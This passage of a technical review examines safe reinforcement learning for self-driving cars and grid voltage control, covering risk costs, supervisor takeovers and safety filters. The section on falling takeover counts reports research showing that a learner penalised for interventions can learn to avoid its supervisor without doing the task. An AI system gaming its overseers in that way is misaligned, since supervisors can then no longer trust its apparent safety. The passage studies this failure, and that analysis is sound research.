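Both terms range from 0 to 1. Uncertainty combines the randomness that the networks predict in traffic with how much their predictions differ. It increases when nearby cars travel at very different speeds from the learning car. A Lagrangian method keeps the average risk below 0.5.

That threshold is loose. Hu and colleagues interpret the predicted cost as the probability of a violation, so an average risk of 0.5 allows a 56% probability with no uncertainty and 44% with the greatest possible uncertainty. A moderately competent policy would easily meet this threshold, and the Lagrangian weight would then fall towards zero. Some of the method's safety probably comes from its other parts, such as a large penalty for unsafe steps in the algorithm's value estimates.

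The hardest test in the traffic simulator SUMO combines junctions without signals, a roundabout, traffic lights and a motorway. The new method collided in 5% of test episodes. (The paper's text gives a rate below 1%, but 5% matches the method's 95% success rate.) The best competing method collided in 12%, a Lagrangian method without the traffic model in 17%, and an unconstrained algorithm in 24%. Over 2,000 training episodes, the new method had about 284 collisions and the Lagrangian method had 454. In a simple left turn with lighter traffic, the new method had no advantage, with a collision rate of 2% against 1%.

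Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method had a collision rate of 6% late in training, and removing the game-theoretic stages raised it by 5 percentage points. No version replaced the risk cost with the plain indicator, so it is unknown how much the risk cost itself contributes. In testing, the program also adds random noise to any action that the model rates as very risky. This is a crude safety filter, and it makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

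### How likely and how severe

Both designs so far treat all collisions alike. Li and Okhrin multiply the probability of each collision by the harm it would do. They predict the paths of nearby road users, check whether any would overlap with the car's planned path, and derive a probability from the distance and the uncertainty of the prediction. Harm to each party depends on Δv, the speed of the collision from that party's side, which is larger for the lighter one:

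**harm = 1 / (1 + exp(4.457 − 0.177 × Δv − k))**

where k is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear impact. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg at 15 metres per second hits the side of a pedestrian of 75 kg who is barely moving. Δv is 14.3 for the pedestrian and 0.7 for the car, so with speeds in metres per second the harm is 0.157 and 0.017. If the probability of the collision is 0.1, the risks are 0.0157 and 0.0017.

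The cost combines these figures in three terms: the average risk, the average difference in risk between any two parties, and the greatest harm to anyone regardless of its probability. Each term has a weight of 3.33, but equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. In the example, the terms before weighting are 0.009, 0.014 and 0.157, so the greatest harm makes up 87% of the total.

Li and Okhrin trained policies on 1,300 recorded Waymo scenarios in MetaDrive and tested them on 75 others. One version counted risk to everyone, another only risk to the learning car, and a third had no risk cost. These are the mean risks with a budget of 0.6:

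| Risk in the cost | Risk to others | Risk to the learning car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Learning car only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| All road users | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Even the selfish cost cut the risk to others by three quarters, since avoiding a collision protects both parties. Li and Okhrin also conclude that including risk to others in the cost makes the learning car itself safer. This held with budgets of 0.6 and 0.75, but with a budget of 1.0 the car trained with the selfish cost had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 compared with 0.031.

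### A moral question inside a parameter

Whoever sets these weights decides how to weigh one person's danger against another's, and the consequences can be hard to see from a table of settings. Suppose the car's risk rises while the pedestrian's higher risk stays the same. The average risk goes up, but the difference between the two falls by twice as much, so the total cost goes down. The total cost can therefore be lowered by making the safer party less safe, even when nobody benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down and often count it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

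The harm formula involves a similar choice. It uses one set of coefficients for everyone, so a pedestrian and a driver with the same Δv get the same score, although only the driver has an airbag.

Li and Okhrin chose to treat all road users equally, but say that a designer who wants to give pedestrians and cyclists more protection can put extra weight on their risk and harm. However, their reward already treats road users differently, with a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Making the weights adjustable also doesn't settle who should set them. Li and Okhrin cite the Moral Machine experiment, in which people's preferences about whom a car should spare varied widely between cultures, and an earlier planner whose weights came from regional guidelines.

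An indicator cost treats every collision as equally bad, which is also a moral judgement, and a much worse one than setting explicit weights. A regulator can at least inspect and dispute explicit weights.

### When a warning makes the car timid

A car that kept the 103-metre distance would often hold up traffic. If every car did so at 108 km/h, a lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour, roughly half of what a busy motorway lane carries. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and each time the policy would incur a cost until it slowed enough to restore the distance. The reachability cost is less prone to this problem because passing close to an obstacle incurs no cost as long as the car can get past it.

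Collision rates alone don't show whether a car is too cautious. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, also measured how often a simulated car froze, meaning that it ran out of time at a junction without signals because it had stopped or barely moved. Compared with an unconstrained algorithm, a Lagrangian method reduced the share of episodes with a collision or other violation from 21.1% to 12.4%. But it froze in 13.1% of episodes, up from 3.5%, and its success rate was almost the same. A method that switches to a recovery policy at a fixed risk threshold froze in 42% of episodes.

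The study's own method, which relaxes its safety filter when the policy is confident and tightens it otherwise, had a violation rate of 4.5% and froze in 3.2% of episodes. A policy can therefore keep violations low without freezing often. Because the study compares whole methods, it can't isolate how much any particular warning sign makes a policy overly cautious.

### When the warning and the crash come apart

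A policy can also satisfy the constraint on its surrogate cost and still crash. The network that estimates V in the emergency study has no input for road grip, so its estimate is the same on ice as on the surfaces where the drivers recorded their runs. On ice, the cost could stay at zero until well after a crash had become unavoidable. The data also contain only stationary obstacles, and Jiang and colleagues leave the case of a car pulling out to future work.

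In the scenarios Li and Okhrin selected, high risk did not always lead to a crash, and a policy with lower average risk could still crash. In a left turn across traffic, the policy trained without a risk cost came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, with a risk to others of 0.7, but did not crash. In another scenario, a car merged from the right while the learning car had priority. A policy trained with the ethical cost, but without extra attention to surprising steps, hit the merging car. Its mean risk to others across the test set was 0.165, less than half that of the policy with no risk cost, which crashed in the same place. Li and Okhrin report average risks for the full test set but no collision rates, so their results can't show how closely risk and collisions are related.

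To show that the choice of cost affects how often vehicles crash, a study would have to keep the algorithm fixed, change only the cost, and count crashes. Jiang and colleagues came closest by comparing V and h, but neither policy hit the obstacle in simulation, so the task was too easy to show a difference in collisions.

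## Training a driving policy under takeover

A surrogate cost lets a policy learn from near misses, but the policy still has to enter dangerous situations to experience them. Even the safest method in the study by Hu and colleagues crashed repeatedly during training. With a human learner, an instructor with a second brake pedal would step in before a crash.

In reinforcement learning with *takeover*, a supervisor watches for danger while the policy is learning and replaces the learner's action when necessary. The supervisor can be a person, a rule-based expert or a teacher policy that learned to drive earlier. A *predictive safety filter* does a similar job using a model of the car instead of a second driver.

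### One training step

Suppose the learner is driving at 20 metres per second, 18 metres behind a lorry.

1. The learner proposes an action, such as "faster".
2. A trigger checks for danger. It can be a minimum distance or time gap (here the gap is 0.9 seconds), or it can simulate the action and look for a collision.
3. If the trigger fires, the supervisor replaces "faster" with, for example, "slower", and the car brakes.
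4. The algorithm stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state as training data. The stored action can be the one the learner proposed or the one the car carried out.
5. The algorithm can also charge the learner for the takeover, by lowering the reward or adding to the cost.

Steps 4 and 5 determine what the policy learns. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) store the action the car carried out. Their program simulates each proposed manoeuvre five steps ahead, and if a lane change would bring the car too close to another vehicle, the car brakes instead. The stored data correctly link braking to what happened next. But they contain nothing about the rejected lane change, so its estimated value remains a guess and the policy may keep proposing it.

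In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) store the proposed action together with the outcome of the corrected action. The learner in effect treats the filter as part of the car. This works while the filter stays on, but the learner can also come to propose reckless actions, because the filter corrects them before they do harm. The same problem arises in energy systems, which a later section covers.

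None of the four driving studies in this section penalizes the learner for the takeover itself. A takeover affects the learner only through the ordinary reward and cost of what happens next. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) instead gives a reward of −1 whenever the supervisor stops the learner and 0 otherwise. Such a penalty gives the learner an incentive to need less correction, but also to avoid the supervisor by any means available.

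### A gate based on safe distances

Handing control to a different kind of driver, such as a rule-based controller, can make a car's behaviour change abruptly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) avoid this by taking the replacement from another neural network trained on the same task. They train up to 11 such networks and let a safety rule choose between them.

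The rule checks whether the nearest cars ahead and behind, in the learning car's own lane and the adjacent one, are too close. For a car ahead, the safe distance is calculated much as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but the rule assumes that the learning car keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes as hard as it can. If the learning car is travelling at 10 metres per second behind a car travelling at 6, and both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 5.3 metres plus the distance covered in the reaction time. A lookup table then converts the four results into a list of permitted actions. For example, if only the car directly ahead is too close, the learning car may slow down or change lanes.

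The choice of action works as follows:

1. One network chooses between going faster, keeping the same speed, slowing down and changing lanes. If the table permits its choice, the car carries it out.
2. Otherwise, another network chooses from the three remaining actions.
3. If the table rejects that choice too, a third network chooses from the remaining two. If this also fails, the car takes the only action left.

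Random exploratory actions go through the same check. For each network, the algorithm keeps a separate record of the actions that the network chose and the car carried out. The reward is the car's speed as a share of its desired speed while the relevant distances are safe, and zero otherwise.

The gate can't always find a safe action. When the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the next lane isn't clear, the table permits only keeping the same speed. This may be the least bad option, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent a crash.

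### Training and test results

Yan and colleagues report the share of training episodes without a collision (the *training collision-free rate*) and the same rate for the finished system. They did all training in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows results for a two-lane road, first in ordinary traffic and then with neighbouring cars that sometimes cut in when the learning car is close.

| Learner | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Cutting in, training | Cutting in, test |
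|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 8.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Lagrangian method | 89.5% | 96.9% | 79.2% | 37.9% |
| Rule-based expert takes over | 91.4% | 89.1% | 46.9% | 78.1% |
| Simple safety check | 100% | 100% | 75.5% | 38.0% |
| Simple check with improved rules | 99.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 87.5% |
| Gate with 11 networks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

The Lagrangian learner's 89.5% still means at least about 160 crashes, because training lasted 500,000 steps and an episode has at most 320, so there were at least 1,562 episodes.

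The simple safety check tries the learner's actions in order of estimated value and takes the first safe one. In ordinary traffic it does as well as the 11 networks, so most of the extra complexity seems unnecessary there, but it fails when other cars cut in. Improved rules raise its test result from 38.0% to 87.5%. Among other things, these rules count a car that straddles the lane marking as present in both lanes, so the check detects a car cutting in before it has finished changing lanes. The complete method adds only another 5.4 percentage points, so how the trigger defines danger seems to matter more here than how the system chooses a replacement action.

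The crash-free training record with cars cutting in is hard to believe, because the finished system crashed in 7.1% of test episodes. At that rate, training would have produced about 110 crashes, and the learner was less experienced then and was also trying random actions. The training traffic may have been milder, or the two rates may cover different kinds of episode, but Yan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The rates also differ sharply in a merging task, where the unconstrained learner's collision-free rate is zero in training and 97.3% in testing. The training rates are therefore best treated as a rough ranking. The paper's claim of collision-free training and deployment holds, at most, for ordinary traffic.

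A policy can also avoid collisions without completing its task. When the car had to exit the highway, the learner with a rule-based expert avoided collisions in 97.8% of test episodes but took the exit in only 0.1%. The gate with 11 networks avoided all collisions and took the exit in 80.2% of episodes.

Yan and colleagues also had ten people drive in a virtual-reality simulator with a moving platform. They report the drivers' average speed and collision-free rate only as points on a chart, without figures or any measure of how much the drivers differed, and describe the drivers' safety as uneven across traffic densities. This is weak evidence that the system drives better than people, especially given how slow the "highway" was. The learning car's top speed was 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, and other cars started at 5 to 6 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the car would need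 75 metres to stop with the same braking, but the policy receives the positions of other cars only within 50 metres.

### A teacher that drives until the end of the episode

Earlier takeover methods, such as Expert Guided Policy Optimization (2021) and Human-AI Copilot Optimization (2022), counted total violations over training, the figure that would matter most to anyone in the car. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2021 method as a baseline for a simulated lane-changing task, but plots crash rates during training without giving a total.

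Their teacher is a policy that learned in a simpler environment, where its only reward was for moving. It is a cautious driver but not an expert at the new task. The trigger uses a magnitude cost based on the time gap to nearby vehicles:

**cost = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 seconds × speed))**

At 20 metres per second, the required gap is 24 metres, so a gap of 18 metres gives a cost of 0.25. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over from the next step until the end of the episode. The teacher can therefore take over only after the car has come too close, and the learner cannot practise recovering.

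The algorithm stores the teacher's and student's steps separately and trains on both. It gives less weight to teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to choose. If the teacher would choose an action with probability 0.8 and the student with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, subject to upper and lower limits. This prevents the teacher's data from destabilising the student's learning when the two drive very differently.

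The reward also penalizes actions to which the teacher assigns a low probability, by adding the Lagrangian weight times the logarithm of that probability. With a weight of 0.5, an action with a probability of 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 1.15. As the student becomes safer and the Lagrangian weight falls, the teacher's probabilities affect the reward less.

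In medium traffic, an untrained student crashed in 75% of episodes and the teacher in 1%. After training, the student also crashed in 1%, but drove faster, at 21.8 metres per second to the teacher's 18.8. A Lagrangian method crashed in 5% of episodes and the 2021 takeover method in 3%. The gaps were narrower with recorded traffic from US Highway 101, where the new method crashed in 9% of episodes, the 2021 method in 11%, and a student that simply started from the teacher's policy in 10%.

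A teacher's takeovers can keep the student out of danger during training without the student learning to drive safely on its own. When Huang and colleagues kept a fixed form of takeover but removed the weighting, the penalty and the adjustable threshold, the finished policy crashed in 34% to 39% of episodes.

### A filter for a drifting car

Zhou and colleagues apply a predictive filter to a car that is deliberately drifting, with its rear tyres sliding, along a curved path. Ten times a second, the learner chooses a curvature for the car to follow and an estimate of the road's grip. The filter then looks for a sequence of curvatures κ₀, κ₁, … that minimises:

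**10 × (κ₀ − proposed curvature)² + the sum of squared changes in curvature**

The sequence of curvatures must keep the car's predicted distance from the path below 1.5 metres and its heading error below 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The filter passes only the first curvature to a separate controller, which works out the steering and drive force. The filter repeats this process at the next step.

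Zhou and colleagues report that the filter failed to keep the car within its limit in early episodes, which contradicts their claim that it ensures safe learning. The filter changed the learner's proposals heavily, yet the car still strayed more than 5 metres from the path, over three times the limit, and this ended the episode. One possible reason is that the filter assumes constant speed, sideslip and rate of turn over the period it predicts. Another is that it corrects only the curvature, so a bad estimate of grip reaches the controller uncorrected. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either explanation or count the violations during training.

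Training with the filter produced a more accurate policy, whose average distance from the path in an 18-second manoeuvre was 26% smaller than that of a policy trained without it. Training took 19 hours and 15 minutes with the filter and 16 hours and 43 minutes without it. As the learner improved, the filter made smaller corrections, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the learner's actions had become safer.

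### What a falling number of takeovers means

Fewer takeovers can mean that the learner has become safer, that the supervisor has become more lenient, or that the learner has found a way to avoid triggering takeovers without performing the driving task.

Huang and colleagues make the supervisor more lenient by design. After each block of 4,000 steps, the algorithm updates the trigger's threshold:

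**new threshold = old threshold + 0.5 × (target takeover rate − recent takeover rate)**

The threshold also stays between zero and a fixed maximum. The target that worked best was for the teacher to drive 5% of steps. If the threshold is 0.2 and the teacher has recently driven for 1% of steps, the threshold rises by 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.02. After 15 such updates it is 0.5. At 20 metres per second, the student may then come within 12 metres of another vehicle before the teacher takes over, compared with 19.2 metres at the start, so the same driving would produce fewer takeovers.

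If takeovers rise above the target, the threshold falls and the teacher intervenes sooner. The teacher's strictness therefore depends on the number of takeovers, which might also serve as a measure of safety. Huang and colleagues report that their method needed fewer takeovers than the 2021 method, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the threshold moves. The fall in the student's own crash rate from 75% to 1% is better evidence that the student became safer.

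Pronovost and colleagues show that a learner can avoid interventions while failing at the task. In their simulated lunar lander, the supervisor intervenes when the craft descends too fast near the ground. A learner whose only objective was to minimise interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed.

They explain this by how much the learner can infer about the task from an intervention. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the learner departs from the best action, the learner can avoid interventions only by following the best policy. But when only one dangerous situation triggers an intervention, a huge range of policies can avoid it, including many that achieve nothing. For example, a car parked on the hard shoulder would rarely trigger a rule about following distance.

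Their solution is to penalise the learner both for interventions and for departing from an earlier policy that already contains some information about the task. With this second penalty, the lander learned to land. The earlier policy has to be useful, though. When they used one that had learned only from interventions, the success rate stayed at nearly 50%.

When the simulated supervisor reacted several steps late, the method that learned only from interventions performed worse because it was harder to tell which action had caused the problem. The method with an earlier policy still performed well. The experiments did not include human supervisors, who may also get tired or come to trust the machine too much. Either would reduce the number of takeovers without making the learner safer.

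A takeover count is most informative when the takeover trigger stays fixed and researchers also report the learner's task completion and crash rates with the supervisor switched off. Yan and colleagues report task completion for merging and exiting, but not how their finished policy drives without the supervisor.

### Still in the simulator

None of the four driving studies trained a policy on a real car. Yan and colleagues used real people in a driving simulator, and Huang and colleagues replayed real traffic recordings around a simulated car. Zhou and colleagues plan to try their method on F1Tenth, a small-scale racing car. Jiang and colleagues used a full-size car for emergency avoidance, as described in the previous section, but the policy it ran had already been trained.

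Li and colleagues present their action check for merging as a promising route to real-world training. Their finished system collided in 0.3% to 0.5% of simulated merges, depending on traffic density. The higher rate, one crash in every 200 merges, would be far too many on a real ramp. In dense traffic, the system's collision rate was 0.3%, the same as that of an unconstrained algorithm.

A real car would also need a takeover trigger that works with imperfect sensors. Yan and colleagues' gate, like the replayed-traffic tests, uses exact positions from the simulator. A vehicle that real sensors missed would not trigger a takeover.

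## Voltage limits in distribution grids

A distribution grid, the last part of the electricity network, carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Its operator must keep the voltage within a few per cent of the nominal value wherever customers connect. Engineers usually write voltages *per unit* (p.u.), as a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 p.u. is 5% too high. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu et al., 2021) recommends voltage control as an early use of learning on the grid because it tolerates fairly large errors and missing a limit has less severe consequences. A voltage outside the limits typically affects a street or a neighbourhood, unlike the failures that cause large-scale blackouts.

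### Why solar panels and car chargers move the voltage

Voltage falls along a line as customers draw power through it. For a single line from a substation to one group of customers, Wang and colleagues approximate the drop as:

**drop = [r × (load − solar output) + x × (reactive load − reactive supply)] / v**

Here r and x are the line's resistance and reactance, and v is the voltage at the customers' end. *Reactive power* flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors. It delivers no net energy but affects the voltage.

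Suppose r is 0.06, x is 0.03 and the substation is at 1.00, all per unit, and v is close enough to 1 to ignore. In the evening, a street has a load of 0.6 and a reactive load of 0.2, so the drop is 0.036 + 0.006 = 0.042 and the voltage is 0.958. When residents plug in their cars, the load rises to 0.9, the drop rises to 0.060 and the voltage falls to 0.94. At noon, the load is only 0.3, the reactive load is 0.1, and rooftop panels produce 1.5. Power now flows back towards the substation and the drop is negative, so the voltage rises to about 1.07.

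The operator can correct the voltage in several ways. A tap changer alters a transformer's ratio, which raises or lowers every voltage downstream. A capacitor bank supplies reactive power, which raises the voltage nearby, but it is either on or off. Batteries can charge to lower the voltage or discharge to raise it. The inverters that connect solar panels to the grid can supply or absorb reactive power, and they react quickly enough to correct the voltage changes caused by passing clouds. Tap changers and capacitor banks are too slow to do this.

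To lower the noon voltage to 1.05, the inverters must absorb about 0.63 of reactive power, which increases line losses by about 36%. Lowering it to 1.00 would take 2.3 of reactive power, but inverters rated 20% above the panels' maximum output, as in Wang and colleagues' simulations, would have only about 1.0 available at full sun.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2020) warns that high voltage can degrade or damage equipment. Low voltage dims lights and can make motors draw more current and overheat.

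### What the standards allow

ANSI C84.1, the American standard, defines a preferred voltage band, Range A, and a wider tolerable band, Range B. The table gives the limits at the point where the utility delivers power. They come from *Voltage Level and Range* (2024), an engineering handbook from the utility PacifiCorp.

| Supply | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 volts | 114 to 126 V (0.95 to 1.05 p.u.) | 110 to 127 V (0.92 to 1.06 p.u.) |
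| 2.4 to 34.5 kilovolts | 0.975 to 1.05 p.u. | 0.95 to 1.058 p.u. |

These limits apply to sustained voltages, not brief excursions such as the dip when a large motor starts. *Understanding Voltage Fluctuations and Steady-State*, an article in the trade magazine EC&M, puts the dividing line at one minute. PacifiCorp requires voltages outside Range A to be infrequent but gives no number. According to *Voltage regulation standards based compliance*, a guide from the measuring equipment maker Power Monitors, the standard does not define "most of the time", and utilities commonly use 95%. Users of the company's software choose the averaging interval, and a longer interval can hide short deviations.

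The European standard, EN 50160, also allows exceptions. According to its scope, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Voltage characteristics of electricity supplied by public electricity networks* (2022), voltages will go beyond the stated values on a small number of occasions. In its long-standing form, the test for low-voltage supplies averages the voltage over ten-minute periods and requires 95% of each week's averages to be within 10% of nominal. This means that 50 of the week's 1,008 periods, or more than eight hours, may fall outside that band.

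A cost applied at every simulation step is therefore a different rule from either standard. Suppose the voltage is 1.04 for nine minutes and 1.09 for one. The ten-minute average is 1.045, which is within a limit of 1.05, but a simulator with one-minute steps would penalize the tenth minute, so the per-step cost is stricter here. With hourly steps it could also be too lenient, because the simulator would miss anything between calculations. To penalize a policy for breaking the European rule itself, a designer would have to give the policy the running ten-minute average and the number of exceptions already used that week.

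### Scoring five buses at one moment

A *bus* is a point in the network where lines or equipment connect. Suppose five buses are at 0.94, 0.98, 1.01, 1.06 and 1.07 p.u., and the limits are 0.95 and 1.05. Three buses are outside, by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. A designer could turn this into a cost in at least four ways:

- The any-bus indicator is 1, because at least one bus is outside.
- The share of buses outside is 3/5 = 0.6.
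- The summed excess is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.04.
- The summed squared excess is 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0006.

Suppose the controller can choose between three corrections, none of which solves the problem completely. The first uses the tap changer to lower every voltage by 0.02. The second lowers every voltage by 0.01 and uses an inverter to lower the last bus a little further. The third leaves the tap changer alone and makes small adjustments at the three buses outside the limits.

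| Correction | Resulting voltages | Any bus | Share | Summed excess | Summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94, 0.98, 1.01, 1.06, 1.07 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.00060 |
| Large tap change | 0.92, 0.96, 0.99, 1.04, 1.05 | 1 | **0.2** | 0.030 | 0.00090 |
| Small tap change and inverter | 0.93, 0.97, 1.00, 1.05, 1.052 | 1 | 0.4 | **0.022** | 0.00040 |
| Local adjustments | 0.942, 0.98, 1.01, 1.058, 1.058 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.024 | **0.00019** |

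The any-bus indicator is the same for all of these corrections and for no action, so it gives the controller no reason to act. The share is lowest after the large tap change, which fixes two buses but lowers the voltage for customers at the first bus to 0.92. The summed excess is lowest after the second correction. The squared excess is lowest after the local adjustments, because it penalises one large deviation more than several small ones, and it is higher after the large tap change than with no action. However, the local adjustments do not reduce the number of buses outside the limits.

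Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, prefer a graded cost to an indicator because it gives the algorithm more to learn from. Their formula for combining several limits can be adjusted between a soft average and the worst excess. A cost based only on the worst bus would also favor the local adjustments here.

The choice of voltage band affects the cost at least as much as the choice of formula. Under the European limits of 0.90 and 1.10, all five buses comply, so all of these costs are zero.

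### The penalty shapes in MAPDN

Wang and colleagues released the simulation environment MAPDN with their 2021 paper, giving researchers a common test for learned voltage control. Each solar inverter has its own controller, which receives measurements only from its region and sets how much reactive power the inverter supplies or absorbs. The three simulated networks have 33, 141 and 322 buses, with 6, 22 and 38 controllers respectively. The simulations combine three years of electricity use data from Portugal with solar output data from Belgium, in three-minute steps.

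MAPDN has no separate cost or budget. The reward at each step is the negative of the average voltage penalty over all buses, minus 0.1 times the average reactive power. Wang and colleagues compared three penalty shapes. L1 is the distance from 1.00 p.u., and L2 is that distance squared. Bowl, which they proposed, is nearly flat around 1.00 p.u. and rises steeply outside the limits, where it equals 2 × distance − 0.095.

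| Voltage | L1 | L2 | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.0049 | 0.0450 |

All three penalty shapes penalise a voltage of 1.02, which is within the limits. With L1, moving from 1.02 to 1.01 reduces the penalty as much as moving from 1.07 to 1.06, so the controllers can waste reactive power on voltages that are already acceptable. L2 gives them only a weak incentive to bring voltages back within the limits.

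Wang and colleagues measured safety as the share of steps in which every bus was within its limits, which is one minus the average of the any-bus indicator. They took the median over seven learning algorithms. L1 had the best safety score on the two smaller networks but the highest power losses on the 141-bus one. Bowl was nearly as safe and kept losses low. L2 had the worst safety score on the two smaller networks, but the best safety score and the lowest losses on the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest that L2's gentler slope suits many controllers, but they didn't test this.

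Switching from the L1 to the L2 penalty changes the weight on voltage as well as the penalty's shape. Bringing a bus from 1.07 to 1.02 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.05 but the L2 penalty by only 0.0045, while the reactive power penalty stays the same. For that correction, L2 therefore gives voltage about eleven times less weight relative to reactive power. Some of the differences in results between the shapes may come from this change in weight. In later work with the same environment, *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) found that L1 performed best in most experiments, which suggests that the best shape also depends on the algorithm.

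Wang and colleagues compared the learned controllers with droop control, the usual alternative, in which each inverter absorbs more reactive power as its own voltage rises and supplies more as it falls. The learned controllers seemed to pick up this behaviour but didn't clearly outperform droop control. On the largest network in winter, one of them adjusted reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased losses and voltage deviation.

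### A software operator that corrects the learner

Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, give the voltage limit its own cost and add the kind of takeover used in driving. The "human" in the study is a program designed to imitate a grid operator's decisions, so the results can't show how real operators would behave, how quickly they would respond or whether they would agree.

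The test network is a modified IEEE 13-node feeder, a small standard model of a distribution line. The policy controls capacitor banks and batteries but not solar output, which varies. Each episode has 24 steps, and the voltage limits are 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. The reward penalises power losses, capacitor switching, heavy battery discharge and ending the episode with the wrong amount of charge.

The cost is the total size of all voltage violations across the network's buses and phases (most of the grid carries power on three phases, each with its own voltage), so it is zero when every voltage is within its limits. Akter and Nazaripouya don't give the exact formula for the total. If it is a plain sum, it matches the summed excess in the five-bus example. During training, the algorithm divides this cost by a constant and subtracts it from the reward with an adaptive weight. The weight follows the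 standard Lagrangian update, based on the average scaled cost, but can't exceed a fixed maximum. Akter and Nazaripouya also describe an adjustment based on the trend in violations, but the published formula has no such term.

Each training step works like this:

1. The policy proposes settings for the capacitors and batteries.
2. A power-flow simulation predicts the resulting voltages before anything changes on the simulated grid. If they are all within the limits, the action goes ahead.
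3. Otherwise, the program tries switching a capacitor at the affected bus and keeps whichever position leaves the smaller violation.
4. If that isn't enough, it adjusts the battery's reactive power and then its charging or discharging. As a last resort, it searches for a better action across the whole feeder.
5. It repeats the corrections until the predicted violations disappear or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. The corrected action then replaces the original.

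The program calculates the size of a battery correction by testing small changes in the simulator. Suppose a bus voltage is 1.06, which is 0.01 above the limit. The program simulates the battery's reactive power at 10 kilovars above and 10 kilovars below its current level, and the two resulting voltages differ by 0.002. Each kilovar therefore changes the voltage by 0.0001, so the battery needs to absorb another 100 kilovars, if it can, to remove the excess.

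The algorithms in the previous section's driving studies could store either the learner's proposed action or the one the car carried out, but not both. Akter and Nazaripouya store both, because the simulator also predicts what the rejected action would have done. Unlike those studies, they penalise the learner when its action is replaced. Suppose the rejected action would have earned −0.2 because of low losses, and the corrected one earns −0.3. After subtracting an intervention penalty of 0.5 and a severity penalty of 0.1, the algorithm records −0.8 for the rejected action, which is now worse than the corrected one. The training also pulls the policy directly towards the corrected actions, and part of this pull fades over time.

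### Zero violations, by a narrow margin

Akter and Nazaripouya then switched off the corrections and tested each trained policy on the same 50 episodes. The comparison includes PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms without constraints; a Lagrangian version of SAC; and an earlier method that corrects only reactive power during training. The published percentages are consistent with 38 monitored voltages at each step, or 45,600 over the 50 episodes, and the counts below assume that total.

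| Method | Voltages outside the limits | Count | Largest deviation (p.u.) | Power loss (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 1,288 | 0.075 | 11.0 |
| SAC | 0.49% | 222 | 0.058 | 5.0 |
| Lagrangian SAC | 0.41% | 185 | 0.061 | 5.4 |
| Earlier correction method | 0.36% | 166 | 0.057 | 5.6 |
| New method | 0% | 0 | 0.049 | 4.4 |

Adding the Lagrangian weight to SAC removed only about a sixth of the violations, and the largest deviation grew. The corrections seem to have contributed much more, but the new method adds the corrections, the pull towards them and the training on rejected actions at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

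The share of time steps with a violation can also be larger than the share of voltages outside the limits. The Lagrangian policy's 185 violations could have occurred together in as few as 5 of the 1,200 steps, or one at a time in 185 of them. The any-bus measure used in MAPDN counts every step in which at least one bus is outside the limits, so by that measure the policy was in violation between 0.4% and 15% of the time.

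The new method's record of no violations is impressive, but its largest deviation, 0.0489, was only about an eighth of a volt from the limit on a 120-volt supply. An ordinary measurement error could hide a violation of that size. Zero violations in 50 independent episodes are also compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6% of episodes. The table gives one figure per method and doesn't show how results varied over repeated training runs, so some of the differences between methods could be due to luck in training.

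The study's voltage limits are another weakness. The standard 13-node feeder runs mostly at 4.16 kilovolts. For customers who take power at that level, ANSI's preferred range, Range A, starts at 0.975 per unit, so a voltage of 0.96 per unit would count as safe in the study but fall below that range.

During training, the new method had slightly higher power losses than SAC and its Lagrangian version, which Akter and Nazaripouya present as a trade-off for safety. They don't explain why it then had the lowest losses of all in the final test.

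### Preventing violations while the policy learns

During training, the new method's violation rate fell quickly to nearly zero. Akter and Nazaripouya point out that the rate measures the actions carried out after correction, so it is evidence that the supervisor worked, not that the policy had become safe. Some violations also got through before the rate fell, probably when the program ran out of useful corrections.

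As with any safety filter, the protection depends on how accurate the model is. In the study, the program that checks actions uses the same kind of simulation as the simulated grid it protects, so its predictions should be almost perfect. Akter and Nazaripouya criticise conventional controllers for depending on precise network models, which utilities often lack, but their own policy also depends on such a model during training. On a real feeder with an outdated network map, the program could approve an unsafe action or needlessly change a safe one.

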